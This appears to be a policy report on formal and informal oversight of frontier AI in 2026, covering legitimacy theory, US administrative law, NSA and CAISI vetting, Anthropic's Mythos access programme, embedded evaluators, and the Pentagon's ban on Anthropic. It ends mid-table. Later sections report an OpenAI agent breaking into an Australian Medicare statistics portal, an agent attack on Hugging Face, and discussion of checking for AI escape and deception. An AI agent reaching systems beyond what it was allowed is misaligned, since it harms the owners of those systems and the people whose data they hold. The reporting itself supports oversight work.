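# Formal and informal oversight of powerful AI systems

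## What makes an oversight decision legitimate, and what US law asks of it

A government can delay the release of an AI model by rule or by request. An agency might publish a rule requiring thirty days of government testing before any company releases a model above a certain level of ability. Or an official might phone one company's chief executive and ask the company to wait thirty days. If the executive agrees, the public gets the model on the same date in both cases. But a company subject to the rule can read it, learn which law it rests on, compare its own treatment with that of its rivals, and sue. The phone call may leave no document, and people outside the conversation may never learn of the delay.

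Both kinds of control now apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other companies build them. These models' ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws, which helps both network defenders and attackers, influenced the US government most in 2026. That year, officials and company executives often decided within days who could use a new model and when, by private letter, telephone call or unpublished agreement. Whether anyone outside those talks has a reason to accept the result is a question about legitimacy. Philosophers, psychologists and judges had worked out partial answers to that question long before AI existed.

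### Formal and informal oversight

Formal oversight is control that officials exercise under a published legal power, by a set procedure, with a record that others can examine. A licence required by statute is one example. Informal oversight works without a legal order, through requests, private talks, pledges or implied threats. Examples include a call to a chief executive and a company's promise to the White House. A company that withholds its own model is not exercising a public legal power, so its decision also falls at the informal end, however fully the company explains it.

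These are the ends of a scale, and some oversight falls between them because it is legally binding but mostly hidden from the public. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal research institute's survey from about 2024, describes an example. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the President demand information from industry, to order the Commerce Department to make developers of large AI models report on their training runs, security and safety tests. Early in 2024 the department said on social media that it had begun to require the reports, but when LawAI wrote the survey, the department had published no proposed rule or further details. The department's "is informed" letters are also binding but only partly open. Each one privately tells a company that it now needs an export licence, under regulations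 that are public.

Guidance can also be open to public objection even though it binds nobody. For example, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the amount that AI adds to what a person can do, and is taking public comments on it until 22 February 2027.

Informal pressure also runs from industry to government. In May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of the leaders of five AI companies. The draft set up a voluntary process for the government to examine frontier models before release and expressly ruled out licensing. Roughly three hours before the ceremony, the White House called it off. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had telephoned the President that morning. Sacks reportedly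 raised the concern that voluntary review would become de facto licensing, in which companies need official approval in practice though no law requires it. On 2 June the President signed a version of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, who favour a settled role for government, argued before the June signing that scrapping the order would still leave officials involved in AI. They would operate under what Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, had called an "opaque and essentially lawless" alternative, gaining access through back channels on terms they set case by case. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that dislikes licensing, disagrees with them about how much the government should control AI but came to much the same view of informal oversight. It described the system that developed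 in 2026 as a disguised licensing scheme, and a worse one than open licensing, because companies can hardly trace or dispute an informal decision.

### Where procedural legitimacy comes from

A decision has procedural legitimacy when people have reason to accept it because of how it was made, whether or not they agree with it. A candidate who concedes after losing a fair election accepts the result for this reason. Procedural legitimacy is especially important in AI oversight because officials often cannot show that they were right. The test results that alarmed them may be secret, and if a delay prevented a cyberattack, there is no attack to cite as evidence.

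Lon Fuller, a legal philosopher at Harvard, gave the best-known account of what governing by law involves. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he describes a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Fuller draws a requirement from each failure. Disputes should be decided by general rules rather than case by case. The rules should be public, clear, consistent, possible to obey and fairly stable, they should apply only to future conduct, and officials should follow them. Fuller held that a total failure to meet any one of these requirements produces something that does not deserve to be called a legal system.

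The eighth requirement matters most for informal oversight. Robert P. George, in *Reason, Freedom, and the Rule of Law*, states it as "the congruence between official action and declared rules". If a government declares that testing is voluntary and then punishes a company for declining, no one can use the declared rule to predict how officials will behave.

But Fuller's list is about rules, and many of the disputes of 2026 each concerned a single company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* separates formal principles, which concern the norms themselves, from procedural ones, which concern how courts and other institutions administer them. Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, thinks theorists have neglected the procedural principles and argues that Fuller's list should be matched by a list of them. Waldron notes that the lawyers of people held without trial wanted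 hearings where their clients could present a case, confront the evidence and argue for their freedom. Clearer rules would not have provided those hearings. Waldron's list includes an impartial tribunal, a chance to present evidence, reasons for the decision and a right of appeal.

The political theorist Paul Gowder, writing on the *Rule of Law*, combines the two concerns in three principles. Regularity means that officials use coercion only when existing and reasonably specific rules authorise it. Publicity means that people can learn those rules, get an explanation on reasonable demand and argue about how the rules apply to them, with the public able to observe. Generality means that officials may not distinguish between people without a relevant reason. All three principles govern coercion, so a defender of informal oversight can object that a request is not coercion on its face. Whether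 the theory applies to a telephone call then depends on whether the company could have refused without suffering for it, which is often hard to establish.

The psychologist Tom Tyler studied legitimacy by asking why people accept decisions that go against them. In 1984 Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone about their dealings with the police and the courts, their opinion of those authorities and how often they broke everyday laws. A year later, interviewers spoke again to 804 of them to see how their experiences in between had changed their views. *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) reports that whether people still saw the authorities as legitimate depended much more on how fairly they had been treated than on whether they had won or lost. People judged fairness by whether they had been able to state their case, whether the official seemed honest and unbiased, whether the decision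 rested on good information, and whether they could get a mistake corrected.

Tyler's findings about encounters such as traffic stops in Chicago may not apply to an AI company with lobbyists and billions of dollars at stake. The evidence is also a pattern in survey answers, so it cannot fully separate cause from effect. A deeper problem is that a courteous hearing may leave people content with a bad decision. Tyler's work gives a government that wants lasting cooperation a practical reason to listen before it acts, but it cannot prove that people ought to accept the decisions they do accept.

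The strongest argument for acting fast and quietly is that good results can make a decision legitimate. It draws on *Governing in Europe* (1999), in which the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. Input-oriented legitimacy comes from participation, with decisions counting as legitimate because they reflect what the people want. Output-oriented legitimacy comes from good results, when government solves problems that people share and could not solve alone. Independent central banks rely heavily on output-oriented legitimacy, since few voters take any part in setting interest rates.

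Defences of secret AI oversight usually appeal to its outputs, meaning the results it produces. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking and electronic intelligence agency, scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them. VandeHei likened this to a secret regulatory regime but still called the government's handling of the matter "smart, proactive thinking". That may well be right, but outsiders can credit good results only if they can find out what the results were, which secrecy prevents. Claiming legitimacy from results therefore requires at least a little openness, even if only to a judge or congressional committee with the necessary clearance.

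### Seven questions for any oversight decision

Taken together these theories yield seven questions, which apply equally to a statute, a letter and a telephone call.

| Question | What it asks | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Which published law lets this person make this decision? | Fuller's eighth requirement; Gowder's regularity |
| Evidence | What facts support the decision, and can anyone else check them? | Tyler on well-informed decisions; Scharpf on results |
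| Published reasons | Has the decision-maker explained in public how the facts led to the result? | Publicity, in Fuller and Gowder |
| Hearing | Could those affected answer, before the decision or soon after it? | Waldron; Tyler; Scharpf on participation |
| Equal treatment | Would another company with a similar model have met the same decision? | Generality, in Fuller and Gowder |
| Independent review | Can somebody outside the chain of command overturn it? | Waldron on appeal; Tyler on correcting mistakes |
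| End date | When does the decision lapse unless somebody renews it? | Scharpf on results |

The end date fits its sources least well. Fuller valued stability, and a rule that expires every ninety days is hardly stable. The reason to ask about an end date is that officials in a hurry act on thin evidence, and a date requires them to reconsider once they know more. This concern appears in most theories of emergency power.

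Haste and secrecy also threaten different items in the table. An official who has only a day can still name the legal power and write down an expiry date. A proper hearing takes longer, though it can follow the decision. Urgency therefore explains a missing hearing but little else. Secrecy mainly harms evidence and published reasons. It also makes equal treatment nearly impossible to verify, since a company cannot compare its terms with terms it has never seen.

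### What the Administrative Procedure Act requires

Some of the seven questions already have legal force in the United States. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review those agencies' actions. It treats rules and orders differently. A rule applies to a class of future cases, such as every model above a given score on a test. An order settles a particular case, such as one company's application for a licence.

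Federal agencies normally make rules through notice and comment, under section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The agency publishes its proposal in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily gazette, and cites the legal authority for it. Anyone may then submit data, views or arguments, which the agency must consider. It publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, ordinarily at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. For a major rule, the process can easily take more than a year. By comparison, Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month span in which companies released six AI models.

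An agency can avoid this delay by skipping notice and comment if it finds "good cause" to believe that they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. It must publish that finding and its reasons with the rule. Courts say they read the exception narrowly, but they do accept it for security threats. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal agencies issued rules without prior comment that let them revoke the licences of foreign pilots whom they judged dangerous. Two Saudi pilots sued, and in *Jifry v. FAA* (2004) the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the agencies' use of the exception because waiting for comments might have exposed aircraft to an imminent hazard. In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the same court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's use of it. The agency had issued a rule without prior comment that let one manufacturer, Navistar,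 pay penalties and keep selling engines that missed an emissions limit, and the court found that only Navistar faced an emergency.

Agencies often skip the first step. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found in 2012 that agencies had issued about 35% of major rules over the previous several years without first publishing a proposal. Good cause was among the reasons they gave most often. The APA has no general requirement that rules expire, so a hastily made rule can stay in force for years.

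A decision about one company's model would usually be an order, and the APA requires much less in advance for orders. Unless another statute requires a formal hearing, the agency can decide informally, without public comment. The company's main protection under the Act is court review afterwards. Section 706 requires courts to set aside agency action that exceeds the agency's legal authority, skips a required procedure, or is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

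The leading case on arbitrariness, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), arose when the Reagan administration dropped a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. Regulators doubted that automatic belts would do much good, but they never explained why they did not simply require airbags. The Supreme Court held that an agency must examine the relevant data and satisfactorily explain how the facts led to its choice. Judges review the record the agency had in front of it and the reasons it gave at the time, so an agency that kept no record, or thinks of its reasons later, will have trouble defending its decision.

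Where no other statute provides for a lawsuit, section 704 lets courts review only "final agency action". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), a final action must complete the agency's decision-making, rather than be a tentative step, and it must fix rights or obligations or carry legal consequences. Denying a licence easily meets both conditions. An official's request that a company wait two weeks probably meets neither, because the official can say that nobody had decided anything and that the company was free to refuse. Congress has also exempted some fields from the Act, including most export-control decisions, and section 553 does not cover military or foreign affairs functions.

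### Why the President's own acts fall outside it

The APA applies to agencies, and the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the President is not one. Massachusetts had lost a seat in the House of Representatives after the Commerce Department counted federal employees stationed overseas, most of them in the armed forces, toward their home states' populations in the census. The commerce secretary reported the figures to the President, who could have had them changed before sending Congress the number of seats for each state. The secretary's report was therefore not final. The President's step was final, but the Act does not mention the President, and out of respect for the separation of powers, the justices declined to apply it to the President without an express statement from Congress.

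*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) extended the point to military base closures. Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that the defence secretary and an independent commission had broken the procedures in the base-closure statute. The Court ruled that the commission's list had no direct effect until the President approved it, so there was no final agency action to challenge. It added that a President who oversteps a statute does not thereby violate the Constitution, and that when a statute leaves a decision to the President's discretion, courts will not review how the President used that discretion.

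If the Commerce Department orders a company to hold back a model for a month, under a statute with no exemption from the APA, the company can ask a court to review whether a statute authorizes the order and whether the evidence supports it. If the President, or a White House aide whose only job is to advise the President, requests the same delay, the company has no claim under the APA. Axios' policy newsletter *AI+ Government* reported that in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI decided to release a model, the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision. By that account, nobody in government had made a decision that could be appealed.

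Informal oversight is most attractive where formal powers are weakest. LawAI concluded that a complete system for tracking and licensing frontier AI would almost certainly need new legislation. An article on the legal site Lawfare likewise found it unclear what authority would let a president force AI companies through a vetting process, but considered voluntary testing possible under existing law. A request needs no such authority, so an official who doubts that an order would survive in court has good reason to make a request instead.

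Courts can still review some White House actions after *Franklin* and *Dalton*. They hear claims that the President has violated the Constitution, and jawboning, which is official pressure on a private party to do what the government has not legally ordered, can violate the First Amendment. When an agency carries out a presidential instruction, courts can review the agency's action in the usual way. Some offices close to the President also have enough independent authority to count as agencies. But each of these routes requires a company willing to sue the government that buys its products and tests its models.

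### CAISI and the NSA

Two federal bodies do much of that testing. One is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's NIST. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* renamed it CAISI in 2025. In late 2026 it became NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's term for AI. CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the most recent ones, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced or removed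 so that testers can find out what the models are able to do without them.

CAISI's independence and openness have both come into doubt. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) cited reports that the centre had been told to stop publishing its findings. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some of CAISI's work is still public, since NIST's page for the centre lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026.

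The NSA handles the classified side. Under the White House order of 2 June, its director uses a secret benchmark of hacking ability to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which are organisations allowed to use a model before, or instead of, the general public. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying that August, "We want access to all the models". *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish the framework for this vetting. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to put the work under civilian control, said it belonged in a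 civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*).

Only handing over a model is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA applies the label "through a classified benchmark you can’t see or contest" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2026). The APA would probably do little to help a company contest the label. *Franklin* is no obstacle, because the NSA is an agency. But the label alone doesn't oblige the company to do anything, so it is doubtful that a court would find the legal consequences that *Bennett* requires. The order also states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government. The company would have to show that the label had harmed its legal position, as well as its dealings with officials.

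## Anthropic decides who may use Claude Mythos Preview

Eight weeks before the White House gave the NSA a role in vetting new models, Anthropic vetted one of its own and decided against releasing it. The company announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. It was Anthropic's most capable model at the time. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reproduces a company statement that AI could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic attributed Mythos's skill at this to its general ability to understand and change complicated software.

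The company instead gave the model to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had equally capable tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners: the technology companies Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

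Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was Anthropic's first model card for a model it was not making commercially available. Outsiders could therefore read the evidence for the decision, though very few could run the model to check it.

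### Who got in

In April Anthropic described its partners as organisations responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. That description fits many companies and does not explain why JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named partners. The criteria became more exact on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further members in more than 15 countries. Anthropic wrote that a successful attack on any of these organisations' code could be catastrophic and that, by its own estimate, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people for most of them. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The announcement did not name the new members.

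The programme left out nearly everyone who writes or runs important software. Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools, but by June it had chosen about 200. It acknowledged that the first group included few members from the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. All eleven named partners were based in the United States.

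Anthropic said that the June expansion followed several weeks of "close collaboration" with the US government, among others, and that conversations with governments had influenced the choice of members. It has not said publicly what it told officials about Mythos, what they asked for, or whether any of them could have refused. By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* described Mythos as the first model to cause panic and reported that the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new models. Anthropic has also limited later versions to small groups of vetted organisations, and during the summer US officials began to control some companies' access lists themselves.

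### Whether the developer should choose

As the developer, Anthropic had tested Mythos and seen what it could do before anyone else, while officials would have had to start from the company's results. Anthropic could also act at once. No US statute clearly let an agency order a frontier model withheld, and the White House was still discussing its plans a month after the company had acted. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who follows AI companies critically, wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the restriction "sounds necessary to me".

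Anthropic reported that its partners in the programme had found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity within two months. But the company said that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching these flaws, and attackers can still exploit a flaw until it is patched.

Anthropic gave up sales of its best product, which defenders of the decision can cite in its favour, but it also stood to gain commercially. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, three of the launch partners, also offered Mythos to participants through their cloud services, and Amazon and Google are major investors in Anthropic. Organisations that reorganise their security work around a model may keep paying for it when the credits run out. This doesn't prove that Anthropic chose badly, since any sensible list of critical software companies would include all three cloud providers, but it does mean that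 an outsider cannot separate the commercial reasons for a choice from the security reasons.

The simplest objection is that nobody authorized Anthropic to decide who gets access. A column in UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants, criticized the company for acting with "No government mandate. No international oversight. No national accountability." When a US agency refuses a company a licence, the company can often demand reasons and go to court. A water utility that Anthropic leaves out of Glasswing has no such right, and neither of Anthropic's announcements describes a way to appeal. The restriction also leaves the utility's software unexamined while its better-connected peers repair theirs.

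Anthropic's control over access matters more as other developers catch up. In June Anthropic expected many of them to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, perhaps without safeguards against misuse. Axios had reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's capabilities. Limiting access therefore gains some time for defenders, and Anthropic alone decides which defenders can use that time. Urgency was a good reason for Anthropic to choose the first partners by itself in April, but a much weaker reason to still have no outside body to hear complaints in June, after eight weeks in which to find one.

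### A safety policy that the company can rewrite

If outsiders cannot appeal, other things may still hold a developer to its word, including its published safety policy. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for and how it will respond to them. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing. The company removed these commitments in February 2026, arguing that if only careful developers stopped, less careful ones would set the pace of AI development.

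That argument may be correct, and Anthropic made the change openly, so critics could see it and object. But the company did not need anyone outside it to agree. A promise to stop is most valuable when stopping is expensive, which is also when a company has the most reason to reconsider it. Fuller's demand for stable rules that officials follow is hard to meet when the same people write, obey and repeal the rules.

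Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has reached the policy's thresholds. In August 2026 it published a risk report that included an assessment of how much AI was speeding up its own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with what is known of the private one. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making the research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

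The difference came to light because METR, an outside evaluator, had read both. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and studies the risk of people losing control of them. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's policy had no effect on this disagreement, since it left the decision to the company.

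### Trustees and a foundation

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have unusual governing bodies that are meant to restrain commercial pressure. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can elect a majority of its board. They can influence a release through the directors they choose, or replace directors who ignore safety. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

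At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation appoints the board of the business. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures and halt the release of a model, which is a more direct power than Anthropic's trustees have. OpenAI's history raises some doubt about how well such powers work under pressure. In November 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

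These bodies can at least stop some actions and learn facts that the company would never publish. But they are part of the organisations they supervise, and they have no duty to hear from outsiders, such as a hospital that wants access to a model or a government whose website an AI agent has broken into.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September. Part of the background was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Both developers later presented their programmes as fulfilling the White House accord of that month, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

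Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explained that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so Anthropic would show it to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees had company equipment, workspace and internal tools. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) noted that Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block publication altogether, although it did not remove anything.

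The first large report under closer access came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews. They took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

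METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so readers could not check most of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

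This last point strengthens an objection that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had raised in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thought it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor checks accounts against agreed standards, but METR had to use its judgement. Where experts could reasonably interpret the evidence differently, other experts would have needed to see it.

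OpenAI's programme is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with METR and three others: Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit research lab; and Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week pilot beginning in December and stated that the access was not comparable to an employee's. The table gives the main terms, including those quoted from OpenAI and Apollo in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

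| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, staff, private risk reports and research data | Its conclusions, with no company veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information |
| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward | Findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
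| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and some staff | Two reports; OpenAI must confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, their raw written reasoning and selected safety tests | A report on released models only |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work proceeds, although OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

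The restrictions on staff contact drew the most criticism. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge but welcomed it because nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything.

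None of these evaluators can stop a training run or a release. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute to the foundation's safety committee, which has the power to act and will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. At Anthropic, METR's strongest means of influence is publicity. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejected the comparison with bank supervisors, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has and that some METR staff have close social ties to the people they assess. METR had disclosed those ties itself. The November reports are evidence against the harshest version of this criticism, because METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on an important question. They do not resolve the objection about authority, since Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

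Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, would keep the evaluators and have the government back them. Leicht argues that officials lack the expertise to do the evaluations and that permanent government staff inside companies would be too intrusive. Evaluators who owed their access to the government could be less friendly to the companies they evaluate. Leicht would prefer a statute but doubts that Congress will pass one in time, and so proposes starting with a phone call from the White House, while admitting that governing this way is objectionable. Companies would then lose some of their control over who inspects them, but the arrangement would rely on the same informal pressure that makes official decisions hard to contest.

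### The Medicare breach

The case for trusting developers depends on them noticing their own mistakes and telling the people affected. A breach in Australia tested this in the summer of 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. OpenAI was running it internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data from the portal. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had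 reached patient records, personal information or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The team found it during a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs, which the company began after the Hugging Face attack. On 10 September OpenAI emailed a Services Australia inbox that collects security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) also reports that Altman had met the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September and, by Marles's account, had not mentioned the breach.

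The breach went unnoticed for up to eight weeks, and OpenAI then knew about it for at least four more before telling anyone in Australia. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of delay. The first delay was a failure of monitoring, which OpenAI eventually corrected without outside help. The second is harder to excuse. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. But Services Australia needed only a two-line warning to close the hole in its portal, and for those four weeks only OpenAI could have sent one.

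*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported on 24 September that the public had learned of the breach from the Australian government. Four days later, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). By then it had identified four agencies whose systems its models had accessed, according to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company admitted that it had mishandled the incident, according to *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026).

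The evaluators who have since arrived at OpenAI might catch a similar breach sooner, since some can read records of training runs, but they might not be able to tell the victim. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as the agent that entered the Medicare portal. Transluce could report its findings to the foundation's safety committee, which would have to decide whether to warn the government concerned. The Australian government now plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

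## The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the courts respond

On 27 February 2026, less than six weeks before Anthropic withheld Mythos, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they were banning the company from all federal work. Within days, Hegseth issued written orders under two procurement statutes that Congress wrote to keep saboteurs out of government computer systems. Anthropic challenged the orders in court. By the autumn, one federal court had ruled against the government on nearly every point, while another had let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

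### From contract dispute to ban

The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August. The two sides agree on most of the facts in it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout, Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, but the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those terms.

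In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon held that no company should have a veto over lawful military operations.

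On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and contractors from working with it. Hegseth said the Pentagon might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

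At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, this meant that a defence contractor could not use Claude to answer customers' questions. The same court noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that neither post cited a statute.

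Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, finished a four-page risk memo on 2 March, one business day after the posts. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. That evening, Anthropic received two letters, one under each statute. A day later, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

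### What the two statutes require

Both statutes let an official exclude a supplier without the usual procedure for barring a contractor. Section 3252 of title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalised electronics industry had made military systems easier to attack. Section 4713 of title 41 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gives a similar power to agency heads, including civilian ones.

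| Step | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defence secretary | The head of the agency |
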